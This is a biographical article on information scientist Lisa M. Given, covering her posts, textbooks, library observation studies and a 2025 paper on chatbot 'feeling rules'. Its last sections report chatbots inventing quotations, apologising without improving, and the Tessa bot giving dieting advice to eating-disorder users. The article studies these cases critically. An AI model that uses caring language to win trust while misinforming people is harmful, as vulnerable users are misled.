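# Lisa M. Given, scholar of how people find and use information

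## Education, university posts and professional service

Lisa M. Given is a Canadian-Australian information scientist and Distinguished Professor of Information Sciences at RMIT University in Melbourne. Her field is information behaviour, the study of how people need, seek, come across, use, share or avoid information. For example, a man who has just been told he has high blood pressure might search the web that evening, then ring a sister who has the same condition. He might notice a newspaper item about salt that he would have skipped a week earlier, and leave a leaflet on strokes unopened because it frightens him. A researcher in information behaviour studies this whole sequence, including the unopened leaflet, and not only whether the search engine returned good pages.

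Given has worked in universities since 2000, first in Canada and from 2011 in Australia. In most of her posts, she has done her own research and been responsible for other people's.

### From Western Ontario to Melbourne

Given earned all her degrees at the University of Western Ontario: an honours BA in English, a Bachelor of Education, a master's in library and information science, and a PhD. She finished the doctorate in 2000 with a thesis on mature students' academic information behaviour. According to *Professor Lisa Given* (2024), a profile published by ATN Universities, a network of Australian universities, she came to the subject by chance. It was growing and offered good job prospects, and she stayed because it let her do original research.

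Given took her first academic post in 2000, at the University of Alberta's School of Library and Information Studies in Edmonton. The dates of her later posts come mainly from her RMIT University staff profile, *Lisa M. Given, FASSA, FASIS&T* (the letters stand for fellowships of Australia's social science academy and her field's international society). She rose from assistant to associate professor in 2004 and became a full professor in 2010. From 2003 to 2006 she was also the school's graduate coordinator, responsible for its postgraduate programme.

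Her main leadership post at Alberta was director of the International Institute for Qualitative Methodology, from 2007 to 2009. The institute promotes and teaches qualitative research across disciplines. Such research interprets interviews, observations and texts instead of relying mainly on measurement and statistics. The post suited her own practice. According to RMIT University's *People*, her methods include grounded theory, in which a researcher builds an explanation from the data instead of testing one chosen beforehand, and discourse analysis, the close study of how people use language to construct a subject. She also does web usability work, which examines how well people manage with a site.

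In 2011 Given moved to Australia as Professor of Information Studies at Charles Sturt University in New South Wales, where she stayed until 2017. From 2014 to 2016 she was also Associate Dean, Research, in the Faculty of Education, overseeing the faculty's research. Her list *Keynote, Plenary & Invited Presentations* includes three talks on wine from 2015, one of them to the annual general meeting of the Tumbarumba Wines Association. She spoke about how the results of grape and wine science reach the people who might apply them, and which messages and media suit that audience. This is a question of information behaviour at work, since a grower may need a finding but never come across it, or come across it in a form that is no use in a vineyard.

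She brought her wine research to Swinburne University of Technology in Melbourne, where it was the topic of her professorial lecture in July 2017. As Swinburne's Dean, Research and Development, for health, arts and design, she was responsible for developing research across a much wider range of subjects than her own.

Sources differ on when Given's deanship at Swinburne ended. RMIT University dates both the deanship and her Swinburne professorship from 2017 to 2022, while other accounts give 2021 as the end of the deanship. In an October 2021 notice, *Association for Information Science and Technology Announces Editor-in-Chief of Annual Review*, the field's international society (ASIS&T) listed the deanship among her previous positions but described her as still a Swinburne professor, in the Centre for Design Innovation, and as a strategic adviser on research capability. She had therefore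 given up the deanship by October 2021, and she left Swinburne when she joined RMIT in 2022.

At RMIT, Given holds a chair across two schools, one for global, urban and social studies and one for computing technologies. She also directs the Social Change Enabling Impact Platform, one of eight such platforms at the university. According to RMIT University's *Enabling Impact Report 2025* (2025), the platforms exist to bring researchers from different disciplines together with partners outside the university, help them plan large projects, and get the results into use. A director's role is therefore more about connecting people than running a department. The eight platforms supported more than 70 events in 2024.

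The best-known product of her platform is the Fanposium of February 2024, a public companion to an academic conference on the singer Taylor Swift. Given designed it to show what RMIT's music industry researchers do, with presentations by fans from Australia, New Zealand, Hong Kong and Japan. More than 500 tickets sold in under 12 hours, ATN Universities reported, and the event won an Australian award for the year's best university communications campaign. This is good evidence of reach, though ticket sales don't measure how much fans learned about the research.

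### The Centre for Human-AI Information Environments

In 2024 Given co-founded RMIT's Centre for Human-AI Information Environments (CHAI), which she directs with computer scientist Falk Scholer. *Falk Scholer* (RMIT University) dates the start of his directorship to 10 May 2024, the most exact date on record for the centre's founding. An information environment here is any setting in which people get information through a system, such as a search engine, chatbot, recommendation feed or online game.

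RMIT University's *Centre for Human-AI Information Environments (CHAI)* gives the centre's purpose as making such environments "safe, ethical, and socially responsible". The centre's diagram of its approach is more informative. It places human information behaviour and the evaluation and measurement of systems at the core, with software, interface design and emerging environments around them. The two core items correspond closely to the work of the two directors. Scholer studies how well search engines, recommender systems and chatbots meet people's information needs and how to measure this, while Given studies the people who have those needs. A system can score well on measures of performance and still fail a user who cannot judge or apply the answer it ranks highest.

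In one of its projects, the doctoral student Jiaman He uses eye-tracking data, including pauses and moments when a person looks away, to study differences in personality. Another is about how gaming influencers shape preteen boys' ideas of masculinity, and a third is about how chatbots imitate emotion.

CHAI calls itself transdisciplinary, meaning that it wants computing researchers and social scientists to develop shared methods instead of dividing a problem between them. Given and Scholer held a two-day workshop on this theme in Melbourne around the start of July 2025. The declared aim of the workshop report, *Transdisciplinarity for socially responsible artificial intelligence* (Cattlin, Given and colleagues, 2026), is "aligning expertise" in the two areas. The staff list suggests that CHAI still has far to go, since 18 of the 25 executives and members whom RMIT names below the directors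 belong to the School of Computing Technologies, while the other seven come from law, media, health and social studies. Having a social scientist as co-director partly offsets this imbalance.

CHAI is separate from the Australian Research Council's Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), a larger RMIT-based body with similar concerns that spans eight universities. Scholer and CHAI's Damiano Spina are both associate investigators at ADM+S, but no formal role for Given is on record. Her RMIT profile mentions none, and her name does not appear in ADM+S's *Chief Investigators* or *Associate Investigators*. *Google turns 25* (Sanderson, Thomas and colleagues, 2023), a piece on Google's future, is the documented link between Given and the centre. She wrote it with three ADM+S researchers, including the centre's director, Julian Thomas.

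### Service to the field

Much of Given's influence on information science has come through unpaid or part-time work for the bodies that fund, regulate and publish it. In Canada she sat on the Council of Canadian Academies' expert panel on research integrity in 2009–2010 and then, until 2012, on the panel that advises the country's three federal research funders on ethics. From 2011 to 2014 she served on the social, behavioural and economic sciences panel of the Australian Research Council's College of Experts. The council is a government research funder, and the college's members assess applications and recommend which to fund. Given was new to Australia, and the work gave her an early view of what social scientists there were proposing to study.

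She now also belongs to the Science and Methodology Committee of the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), according to IPIE's *Lisa Given*. The panel is a scientific body that assesses evidence on threats to the world's information supply, such as disinformation.

Given has been president of two learned societies, and published dates conflict for both. The larger is the Association for Information Science and Technology (ASIS&T), founded in 1937, whose members include scholars and practitioners. She was its president for one year, from the annual meeting of late 2017 to that of November 2018, and served on the board for a year before and a year after. Some biographies date her presidency to 2017–2018, but RMIT University gives 2016–2019, which also includes her terms as president-elect and past president. Members elected her president-elect in 2016, and in her candidate's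 statement, in ASIS&T's *2016 Elections*, she wrote of serving "over the next three years". Minutes in the January 2018 issue of *Inside ASIS&T*, which also carries her column (Given, 2018), call her the "2017-18 President" and list a past president and a president-elect beside her. The society's roll of presidents lists her under 2018.

RMIT dates her service with the Canadian Association for Information Science to 2005–2008, while other accounts list her as chair in 2006–2007. This discrepancy probably has the same explanation as the earlier one.

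She wanted ASIS&T to hold events at hours that suited members outside North America, recruit more working librarians and people from other disciplines, and run workshops on research design. She also proposed a system for passing documents from one committee chair to the next, since such hand-overs had helped her when she chaired the 2015 conference. Once in office, she began reviewing whether each committee still served the society's strategic plan.

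The most visible result for members abroad was the choice of Melbourne for the 2019 annual meeting. The association had first met outside North America in 2016, in Copenhagen. Given, a founding member of its Asia-Pacific chapter, hoped the Melbourne meeting would bring in new members from the region. The board had already settled on Australasia in August 2017, and chose Melbourne over Hong Kong, Singapore and Brisbane because it offered attendees the best hotel rates.

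ASIS&T later put her in charge of two journals, one after the other. The first was the *Annual Review of Information Science and Technology* (ARIST), which publishes long surveys of the research on a chosen topic so readers can learn the state of a subject without tracing every paper. The society had published ARIST from 1966 to 2008, and its board approved a revival in 2021. Given, who had relied on the old series as a doctoral student, became editor-in-chief of the relaunch in October 2021. She had more than a decade of missed literature to cover and no current pool of authors or reviewers used to writing for it.

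Her second editorship is of the society's main research journal, the *Journal of the Association for Information Science and Technology* (JASIST), published continuously since 1950. The journal's editor-in-chief makes the final decision on which studies it publishes, and these cover subjects well beyond her own. The August 2026 issue, for instance, included papers on sleep trackers, the moderation of search engines' autocomplete suggestions, and the output of AI dialogues considered as documents.

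Given became editor-in-chief of JASIST in mid-2026. In January, ASIS&T announced in *Search Launches February* (2026) that the journal's editor, Steve Sawyer of Syracuse University, would retire in July. The society named Given as his successor in an undated notice, *Given Named JASIST Editor-in-Chief*, which appears among its posts for May 2026. Jia Tina Du of Charles Sturt University became interim editor of ARIST for the rest of Given's term. By the August issue, ASIS&T's *JASIST* page listed Given as editor-in-chief. Some biographies, including one list on her RMIT profile, still show her as editor of ARIST.

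ASIS&T's president, Maria Bonn, credited Given with having "renewed that journal's vitality" at ARIST. Announcements of this kind usually include praise, so the appointment itself carries more weight. The board had watched her edit one of its journals for over four years before it gave her the more important one.

### Awards and grants

In 2021 Given received an award for outstanding contributions to information behaviour research, the award closest to her own specialism. IPIE calls it her discipline's highest honour, which is a strong description of a prize from one special interest group within ASIS&T. Given had once chaired that group, but its members are the people best placed to judge work on how people seek and use information. Her election to the Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia in 2022 shows wider recognition, because the academy's fellows come from across the social sciences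 and few are information scientists. In 2024, thirteen years after she left Canada, the Canadian Association for Information Science gave her a career achievement award.

RMIT also reports that she appeared every year from 2021 to 2025 in a Stanford University and Elsevier list of the top 2% of researchers by citation. This shows that other scholars use her work, but the citations counted can include those that dispute it. She received the vice-chancellor's award for supervising research students at Charles Sturt University in 2015 and at RMIT in 2025.

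Given's research funding totals over $11 million, from Australian and Canadian agencies, according to her speaker's biography at the Wheeler Centre, a Melbourne literary organisation. Academics usually win such sums in teams, and both of the current grants that RMIT highlights have another lead investigator. The larger grant, A$4.75 million from the Australian Research Council, funds a research hub on sensors that detect contaminants, which runs from 2025 to 2030 under Sumeet Walia. Given leads the hub's work on ethical design and on whether people will adopt the sensors. She told ATN Universities that most technology serves "the designer's hopes and dreams" and neglects users' needs. At the hub, she can raise this with engineers while the sensors are still in development.

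The smaller grant, A$371,000 in 2025, comes from the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, and funds the study of gaming influencers and boys. Lauren Gurrieri of RMIT leads the study, which CHAI lists among its projects. The team is also preparing guidance for parents and carers on the harmful content that boys encounter in and around games.

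## The reference books she wrote and edited

### Looking for Information, from Case to Given

Given is now the first-named author of *Looking for Information*, a textbook on information behaviour. Donald Case of the University of Kentucky wrote the first edition, which was published in 2002 and won ASIS&T's award for the best information science book. He revised it in 2007 and 2012. In a review, Jannica Heinström (2013) called the third edition a bestseller and a standard textbook.

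Case wanted to change the field as well as survey it. Many earlier researchers had used questionnaires to find out which sources people consulted, often to help libraries decide how to divide their resources. According to Charles Cole's 2017 review of *Looking for information*, Case hoped to turn attention to the reasons behind people's behaviour, including why they avoid information that might help them. Frances Hultgren reviewed the original edition in 2003, and her library school in Sweden put it on the required reading list. She praised its clear style but complained that it neglected studies of children and research on how information seeking relates to learning. She also expected students to photocopy the book because it cost $89.95.

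Given joined as co-author for the fourth edition in 2016. Cole describes a moderate revision that added about 200 references and removed 100. The methods chapter grew, especially on qualitative research. This probably reflects Given's influence, since she had directed an institute for qualitative methods and edited an encyclopedia on them, though she and Case share credit for the whole book.

The fifth edition, published in 2023 with Given as lead author, is close to a new book. Case became second author, and Rebekah Willson of McGill University joined as third. Willson had taken her master's degree at Alberta and her doctorate at Charles Sturt while Given worked at each university. The literature had outgrown the old format, and Given, Case and Willson (2023) explain in *Looking for Information* that they rebuilt the book rather than publish two volumes. They made each chapter self-contained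 so that lecturers could assign one without the rest. The page counts below come from T.D. Wilson's review of *Looking for information* (2023).

| | Fourth edition (2016) | Fifth edition (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Case and Given | Given, Case and Willson |
| Subtitle | A Survey of Research on Information Seeking, Needs, and Behavior | Examining Research on How People Engage with Information |
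| Chapters | 11 | 6 |
| Models presented in detail | 12 | 5 |
| Works cited | Over 1,500 | Over 1,200 |
| Pages | 542 | 349 |
| Study aids | Glossary, sample questions, annotated readings | Sidebars, three recommended readings per chapter |

### What the fifth edition covers

The opening chapter is about the field's vocabulary, which researchers have never agreed on. Some prefer "information practice" to "information behaviour" because it stresses habits that people share with those around them. Others prefer "information experience", which stresses the meaning people draw from information in daily life. Given and her colleagues use "information behaviour" as the broadest term and define nine narrower activities and conditions under it, including seeking, sharing, browsing, encountering (coming across something useful by accident) and avoidance. They don't try to settle the disagreement,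 which they regard as a strength of the field.

They are just as reluctant to settle on one definition of "information". A common definition is whatever reduces uncertainty, but a medical diagnosis can increase it. A walker can learn from dark clouds that rain is coming, although nobody intended to send a message. Ten sidebars list myths about information, such as the beliefs that more is always better and that relevant information exists for every need. All this is an accurate picture of the field, though it may frustrate a student who wants one definition to learn for an exam.

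The next two chapters survey the research. Older studies mostly grouped people by occupation, so the second chapter covers academics, professionals, managers and workers in creative industries. The third is organised by situation, with sections on health, education, leisure, politics, shopping, and immigration and asylum. Newer studies of this kind might include a nurse as a patient or a voter rather than as a nurse. The last three chapters cover theories and models, research design, and criticism of the field and its future.

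The book leans towards interpretivist theories, which start from the meanings people give to their own situations. It gives them about eight pages, compared with about one for positivist theories, which treat behaviour as something to measure and explain from outside. The interpretivist theories include sensemaking, associated with the communication scholar Brenda Dervin, who describes people as running into gaps in their understanding and looking for ways to bridge them. Another group comes from phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience as people live it.

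Models are more concrete than theories. A model in this field is usually a diagram of the steps a person goes through and the influences on each step. The first edition highlighted five models, the third nine and the fourth twelve. The fifth edition returned to five, one of which is Wilson's. Of the other four, Carol Kuhlthau's describes the stages of a search and how the searcher's feelings change. Savolainen and Thomson's covers information practices in everyday life. Robson and Robinson, in *Building on models of information behaviour*, combined seeking with communication, so their diagram also includes the people who provide information. Meyer (2016), in *Untangling the building blocks*, designed a model for explaining the subject to novice researchers.

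The models by Kuhlthau, Wilson, and Robson and Robinson were already in the fourth edition, while Meyer's came out too late for it. The cuts removed some familiar models from the main list, including James Krikelas's, which had been there since 2002. *How things fit together*, a later paper that proposes a general model of the field, counted fifteen models cited in the fourth edition beyond the twelve, and found that few models explain the field as a whole. Students lose some history through the cuts, but five models they can compare closely are probably more useful to them than a list of 27.

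### Wilson's model worked through an example

Wilson has redrawn his model several times, and the best-known version dates from 1996. The man with high blood pressure from the start of this account can serve as the example.

The model begins with a person in a context, here a 55-year-old man who works nights and whose father died of a stroke. His diagnosis means he needs information, but people don't always search for the information they need. Wilson therefore puts an "activating mechanism" next, which he takes from psychological research on stress and coping. If the man is worried and expects the answer to calm him, he may look things up. If he expects it to frighten him, he may cope by leaving the leaflet on strokes unopened.

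If he does want to know more, his circumstances can help or hinder him. Wilson groups these as psychological, demographic, interpersonal, environmental, and source-related. The man sleeps through the clinic's opening hours, which is an environmental barrier. He gets on well with his sister, who has the same condition, so she is easy to ask. A medical journal would be more authoritative, but it is expensive and full of terms he doesn't know.

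A second activating mechanism concerns what he expects from each source. He weighs the likely reward against the cost or risk, and asks whether he is capable of using the source. Psychologists call belief in one's own capability self-efficacy. Ringing his sister seems worthwhile, and he is confident he can do it. The journal might offer a greater reward, but he doubts he could follow it.

Only then does the model reach information seeking, which Wilson divides into four types:

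- **Passive attention:** the man hears a remark about salt on the radio while he is driving.
- **Passive search:** he looks for a soup recipe and happens to find one designed for people with high blood pressure.
- **Active search:** he types his symptoms and medicine into a search engine.
- **Ongoing search:** once he knows the basics, he checks every few months for new advice.

Finally, he processes and uses what he has found. He cuts down on salt, his next reading is lower, and he wonders whether he still needs the tablets. This new question arises in a changed context, and the cycle starts again.

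The model is useful to a clinic because it separates failures that look the same from outside. A clearer leaflet would help a patient who doubts that he can understand it, but not one who is afraid to open it. The model can't predict how much fear will turn a particular person from searching to avoiding. Wilson himself, in *A general theory of human information behaviour*, accepts that a model isn't a theory and that a theory is needed to explain how the model operates.

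### The new subtitle and the reviews

The example also helps explain the change of subtitle. "Information seeking, needs, and behavior" emphasized the man's web search and the need behind it. "How people engage with information" applies equally to the radio remark, the unopened leaflet and the change in his diet. Given and colleagues write in their preface that the field had moved beyond seeking and needs to include "use, creation, and embodiment". Embodiment refers to the body's role, as when the man learns from a headache that he has missed a tablet. They also wanted readers from outside information science, such as health researchers dealing with false claims about vaccines, and the new subtitle is easier for those readers to understand.

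Case had been interested in avoidance from the beginning, so the change is smaller than it may seem. The book gives new prominence to a position that Given defends elsewhere, that researchers should study a person's dealings with information as a whole and in context. The third chapter, *The Complex Nature of Information Behavior*, opens with a quotation on complexity from a 2021 article she wrote with Sarah Polkinghorne.

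Because of this focus on the person, the authors left out studies concerned only with how people search particular systems, including much of the research on the internet, social media and library catalogues. They had practical reasons, because that literature is huge, but a reader who wants to know how people use search engines will need another book. Artificial intelligence is also missing from the final chapter's list of global "megatrends". Wilson forgave the omission, since AI had only begun to affect information behaviour that year, and he expected the next edition to have a section on it. That section would be hard to write if the book still excluded studies concerned only with searching particular systems. In a conversation with a chatbot, the system's replies shape what the person asks next, so a researcher can't easily study one without the other.

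Wilson strongly praised the fifth edition. He found it better structured than the fourth, though he advised readers to keep the older book for its additional material. His main complaint was that the reference lists at the ends of chapters took up 71 pages, in a book with only 184 pages of text. He thought removing them might have lowered the price. Cole praised the fourth edition even more warmly, writing, "Every sentence of Looking for Information oozes quality, care, and thoroughness".

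Both reviewers had ties to the book. Wilson's model is one of the five that remained in it, and Cole's review appeared in ASIS&T's journal, where Case sat on the editorial board. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field, but citations are firmer evidence of the book's standing than these reviews. Wilson estimated from Google Scholar in July 2023 that the editions together had more than 4,000 citations. Given deserves credit for only part of that total, which includes citations to the three editions that Case wrote without her.

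### The SAGE encyclopedia

Given contributed to *The SAGE Encyclopedia of Qualitative Research Methods* (2008) mainly as its general editor, with overall responsibility for what it covered and who wrote it. Specialists wrote and signed the entries. Kristie Saumure, also at the University of Alberta, was managing editor. The ten members of the editorial board included John Creswell and Norman Denzin, two of the best-known writers on qualitative methods. All ten worked in the United States, Canada, Britain or Australia, a narrow range of countries for a work on how to study people everywhere.

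The encyclopedia has two volumes, just over 1,000 pages and about 480 entries, from "Abduction" to "Writing Process". Most entries explain a method, a theory or a practical problem, such as how to leave the field once a study is over. Some cover dance and poetry as means of research. Entries on statistics and random sampling help newcomers see what qualitative researchers do differently. Others describe software, journals, conferences and organisations, including the institute Given then directed. These were likely to date faster than entries on methods such as interviewing.

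According to one review of *The Sage Encyclopedia of Qualitative Research Methods*, most entries are two to four pages long and introduce their topics to readers across the humanities, social sciences and health sciences. The set cost $350, which made it more suitable for libraries than for students to buy.

The entry on ethnography, by the anthropologist David Fetterman, shows how well the format can work. Ethnography is the description of a group or culture, usually by a researcher who spends a long time among its members. Fetterman explains the main concepts, then covers methods, equipment, analysis, writing and ethics. He distinguishes the "emic" view, held by insiders, from the "etic" view of the outside social scientist, and argues that good ethnography needs both.

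He also gives an example from his own research. School records from the rural American South showed very poor marks but high attendance. This puzzled him because in the cities he knew, students with poor marks dropped out. Then he drove to one of the schools, past miles of cotton, rice and soy fields, and realised that the students had nothing else to do. The example can show a beginner why researchers should visit the places their figures describe.

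David Altheide's entry on ethnographic content analysis, a way of studying documents, is closer to a set of instructions. The analyst drafts a data sheet, tests it on several documents, revises it and then adds more cases, letting new categories emerge. In a study of fear in the news, for instance, the sheet might record each report's date, topic and sources, and whether "fear" appears as a noun, verb or adverb.

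Each entry ends with cross-references and a short reading list. Three of Fetterman's six recommended readings are his own, as are three of Altheide's four. Asking leading practitioners to explain their own methods gave the encyclopedia authority and good examples, but a reader looking for arguments against a method might have to find them elsewhere.

Chenail (2008) welcomed the encyclopedia because it filled a gap for a standard, comprehensive reference work, and praised its concise, readable entries and distinguished contributors. He too was reviewing as an insider, since he co-edited *The Qualitative Report*, a journal with its own entry in the second volume.

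### Two further books

Given is the sole author of *100 Questions (and Answers) about Qualitative Research* (2016), also from SAGE. It suits readers who have a problem but may not know its technical name, while the encyclopedia helps those who already have a term to look up.

*Critical Theory for Library and Information Science* (2010), which she edited with Gloria Leckie and John Buschman, is for more advanced readers. Critical theory is a tradition of social thought that examines how power works through institutions and ideas that people take for granted. The contributors introduce thinkers such as Michel Foucault and Jürgen Habermas and apply their work to libraries and information. For example, a librarian might use Foucault to ask who decided how a catalogue classifies people, and what those categories make harder to find. A model of information seeking that Leckie developed with two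 colleagues was among the five in the first edition of Case's textbook.

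## Three studies, from mature students to chatbots

### The making of the "mature student"

In her doctoral research at Western Ontario, Given questioned the category of "mature student". Most Canadian universities then applied it to anyone aged 21 or over who had been out of formal education for at least three years. The rule grouped a 22-year-old who had spent three years working in a shop with a retired nurse of 65.

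Given calls this identity socially constructed, meaning that people create it through admission rules, official documents and everyday talk. It still has practical effects, because librarians plan classes and opening hours for the students they imagine. *The Promise of 'Lifelong Learning' and the Canadian Census* describes two of these imagined students. The "traditional" student has come straight from high school and has no family to look after. Orientation sessions taught newcomers to manage money away from home and to drink responsibly, but few dealt with day care. The "adult learner", a figure from educational research, is experienced, self-directed and highly motivated.

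Given also objected to the flattering picture of mature students as highly motivated. A 45-year-old who puts off every essay gets little from a service planned for highly motivated students, and may feel out of place in a procrastination workshop designed for teenagers.

Her research had two phases. In the first, she analysed 2% samples of the 1991 and 1996 Canadian censuses, each covering about 800,000 people. She wanted to test a stereotype common in the literature, the divorced mother on a low income who studies part-time. Among part-time students over 21 in 1996, 42% were men, 37% had never married and 44% reported incomes above $30,000.

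These figures are weaker evidence than they look, as Given partly acknowledged. The census form didn't ask whether people had left education and come back, and it put high school, college and university into one category. Her sample therefore included 22-year-olds who had never left, many of whom would be unmarried because of their age. She also tested how well age, sex and income predicted who in Ontario was attending school. The model correctly classified 96% of those who were not attending but only 57% of those who were, and replacing income with marital status made almost no difference. Given concluded that other factors influence the decision to return. That is plausible, but the gap may partly reflect the fact that most people were not at school, since models of this kind usually classify the larger group more accurately. The census work is most convincing as a criticism of the questions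 officials left out.

The second phase, 25 in-depth interviews with mature students, revealed more about their reasons for studying. Only one student planned to return to her job and saw her studies as a route to higher pay. The others mostly hoped to go on to a law degree or wanted to study for its own sake. Government publications of the time, by contrast, promoted lifelong learning as a way to make workers more competitive. All 25 students described a mismatch between what the university expected of them and what the library offered. For instance, night classes in library skills were meant for adults, but many students' lives were too irregular for any fixed class. The group was too small to show how common each motive was, but it does show that adult learners don't all fit one image.

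Given's list *Journal Articles* includes three papers from 2000 to 2002 on mature students. In one, *The academic and the everyday* (2002), she used interviews to show how looking for information for coursework overlaps with looking for it in daily life. For example, a father taking a psychology course might write an essay using what a school counsellor once told him about his son, then use the course reading at the next parents' evening.

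Later interviews in Scotland include real cases of this overlap. *Information literacy in adult returners to Higher Education* (Anderson, Johnston and McDonald, 2013) reported on 18 people taking an evening course that prepares adults for university. One relied on her daughter, who was studying Spanish. Another got books through two workmates who were students at other universities. A librarian who looked only at the university's loan records would miss both. Anderson and colleagues also found that students trusted textbooks over websites without good reasons, so help with finding sources did not necessarily make them better judges of what they found.

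Clark (2014), in *Exploring the lived information seeking experiences of mature students*, called Given's work a useful first step but pointed out that it was a broad overview that did not follow anyone through a whole search. Clark therefore used Kuhlthau's model of the stages and emotions of a search to study two students in Oklahoma for a semester as they wrote research papers. Her approach shows where a particular student gets stuck, which Given's does not, but two students are an even smaller sample than Given's 25.

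### Sweeping the library

Given and Gloria Leckie next studied how people use large public libraries. Because interviews depend on what people remember and are willing to admit, the two researchers added direct observation to interviews and questionnaires. They published *"Sweeping" the library* in 2003, and an authorised Spanish translation, *Observaciones en la biblioteca*, followed (Given and Leckie, 2006).

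Critics at the time said the digital age had made central libraries unnecessary. Defenders replied that the libraries were among the last truly public places in a city. Given and Leckie thought both sides had too little evidence about what people did there. They borrowed the "seating sweep" from studies of shopping centres. In this method, an observer walks through a building and notes who is sitting or standing where and what each person is doing.

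The study covered the Toronto Reference Library and the central branch of the Vancouver Public Library. Four researchers divided the floors among themselves and walked them in the morning, afternoon and evening, from Monday to Saturday, except when the libraries were closed. Their checklist had 60 items covering each person's sex, rough age, belongings, activity and location. The team collected so much data that it analysed only three days from each library, which came to 2,779 observations in Toronto and 4,368 in Vancouver.

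| Share of those observed | Toronto men | Toronto women | Vancouver men | Vancouver women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At a work table | 60% | 57% | 55% | 53% |
| At a computer | 14% | 12% | 14% | 15% |
| In the café or gallery | 6% | 6% | 8% | 10% |
| Reading | 54% | 51% | 64% | 58% |
| Writing | 19% | 22% | 18% | 24% |
| Talking | 12% | 18% | 14% | 20% |
| Using a library computer | 15% | 13% | 13% | 14% |
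| With food or drink | 5% | 10% | 8% | 11% |

Reading was the main activity for every age group and at every time of day. Talking was about as common as using a computer, and people ate and drank despite signs forbidding it. Given and Leckie advised libraries not to give up tables for computers, and to provide rooms where people could talk. They knew that such rooms bring problems, as in Vancouver, where private tutors occupied the study rooms for hours at a time.

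The figures for computer use need more careful interpretation, because the number of machines limits how many people can use them. In a library with 300 visitors and 40 computers, a sweep can find at most about 13% of visitors using a computer, even if others are queuing. The questionnaires suggest that demand was higher than the sweeps imply. Just over a third of Toronto users and about half of those in Vancouver said they had come to use electronic resources. Comparing the cities is also risky, since the team observed Toronto in July and Vancouver in early autumn, when students were back in class.

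Another difficulty was that regular visitors began to notice the observers. The team had put up posters about the study and recorded no names, but by the end of one week, a group of men who always sat at the same table were nudging each other and turning to watch the researcher. She and her colleagues began filling in their sheets behind bookshelves or pretending to study, so that people would behave as usual. This made the observation less open than the posters suggested.

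### What a sweep leaves out

Suppose the man with high blood pressure spends an afternoon in the Toronto library. At two o'clock an observer ticks "male", "30–60", "work table" and "reading". This record helps the librarian decide how many tables to keep, but she still won't know what he was reading, whether he understood it, or whether he had wanted a computer and found them all taken. Given and Leckie accepted that sweeps record what people do but not why, and recommended combining them with interviews or questionnaires.

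Sweeps also count long visits more often than short ones. Suppose 24 women each visit one floor for 20 minutes, at evenly spaced times over a four-hour afternoon, while four men stay the whole time. At any moment an observer will find the four men and about two women, so two thirds of the people in the sweep are men, although women made up 24 of the 28 visitors.

Earlier research had found that women used public libraries most, but men made up 61% of those observed in Toronto and 56% in Vancouver. Central libraries may attract more men than smaller branches do, or the men may have stayed longer. Sweeps that don't follow individuals can't separate the two explanations. The difference hardly matters for planning seats, because the same number of chairs is occupied in both cases.

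Given later extended the method with Heather Archibald in *Visual traffic sweeps* (2015). As Given explains in *New Article*, a short notice on her website, they combined observation with a geographic information system, software that links data to positions on a map. Unlike a table of percentages, a map can show a librarian whether the visitors who are talking are beside the quiet desks.

A thesis that Given supervised at Alberta shows what maps can add. For *Mapping Users’ Activities and Space Preferences in the Academic Business Library* (Simpson, 2007), Heather Simpson walked through a small academic business library three times a day, on two days in each of three months, using a handheld computer to record what she saw. She then mapped where people read, talked, slept and used laptops. One map marks where students had run cables across a walkway, a hazard that a count of laptops would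 not have revealed. Simpson also gave out a questionnaire, and users' requests for more power outlets explained the cables.

Other librarians took up the original method. *Seating Sweeps Report* (MacDonald and Haug, 2012) describes how staff at Edmonton's public library swept 16 branches. Francine May and Alice Swabey combined sweeps with questionnaires on five campuses and found very similar patterns of use in different types of library, according to *Research Paper*, Price's (2015) notice about their study. Ordinary library staff can carry out sweeps cheaply, which probably explains much of their appeal.

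### Chatbots and feeling rules

In *I think I misspoke earlier. My bad!* (*New Media & Society*, 2025), Given, Sarah Polkinghorne and Alexa Ridgway studied the problem of interpreting a chatbot that apologises or expresses concern. Users have to guess what lies behind the words, much as an observer in a library has to guess what lies behind people's behaviour, but there may be no feeling behind a chatbot's words.

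Their main concept is "feeling rules", a term the sociologist Arlie Hochschild used in 1983 for social norms about which emotions to feel and show in a given situation. Guests at a funeral should feel sad, or at least look sad. A waiter who brings the wrong dish should be sorry, and a customer who hears a decent apology is expected to calm down. People learn these rules so early that they rarely notice they are following them.

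Given and her co-authors examined three systems with very different purposes:

- **ChatGPT**, from OpenAI, is a general-purpose assistant. It was released in November 2022.
- **Tessa** was the chatbot of the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity. The charity withdrew it in 2023, after users reported that it had given them dieting advice.
- **Replika**, from the company Luka, is a companion app that dates from 2017. Emotional response is the main thing it offers.

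Tessa had therefore been offline for about two years when the paper appeared, and the ChatGPT models that people use in late 2026 are newer than any the authors could have examined.

The authors argue that chatbots that seem caring can win trust quickly, which gives them more power to misinform. Suppose a user points out that ChatGPT has invented a quotation, and it apologises. Under the ordinary feeling rule, the user should now be more forgiving. But a person's apology also suggests that they will take more care next time, whereas the chatbot may invent another quotation in its next reply. The danger was greater with Tessa, because a kind tone could make harmful advice more persuasive to someone already ill.

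The paper's main result limits this argument. The tools followed basic feeling rules, such as apologising for an error once someone had noticed it, but this alone "may not sustain user interest". Users were especially likely to lose patience when the failure to provide meaningful, accurate information became "intolerable". Three contrasting cases are a good way to find such a pattern, but they can't show how many users respond this way or how many errors they will tolerate. The point at which users lose patience has probably shifted since then, because newer models make fewer obvious mistakes. Users may trust a friendly chatbot for longer and have more trouble spotting the errors that remain.

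### Whether chatbots "exploit" feeling rules

The paper's subtitle refers to how AI tools "exploit society's feeling rules". "Exploit" can simply mean "make use of", and the paper's examples support this weaker sense, because an apology works on users only if they already know what apologies are for. The stronger sense is taking unfair advantage of someone, which implies that somebody benefits at another person's expense.

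*Beyond bullshit*, a philosophical paper on chatbot apologies, argues that chatbots can offer only "rote apologies" because they lack the capacities a moral agent needs to apologise. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), in *A New Year’s Resolution for Everyone*, object more generally to describing AI systems as if they could act like people. Writing for the American privacy group EPIC, they argue that such language helps technology companies control the debate about regulation. They think saying that "tools exploit" people misplaces the blame.

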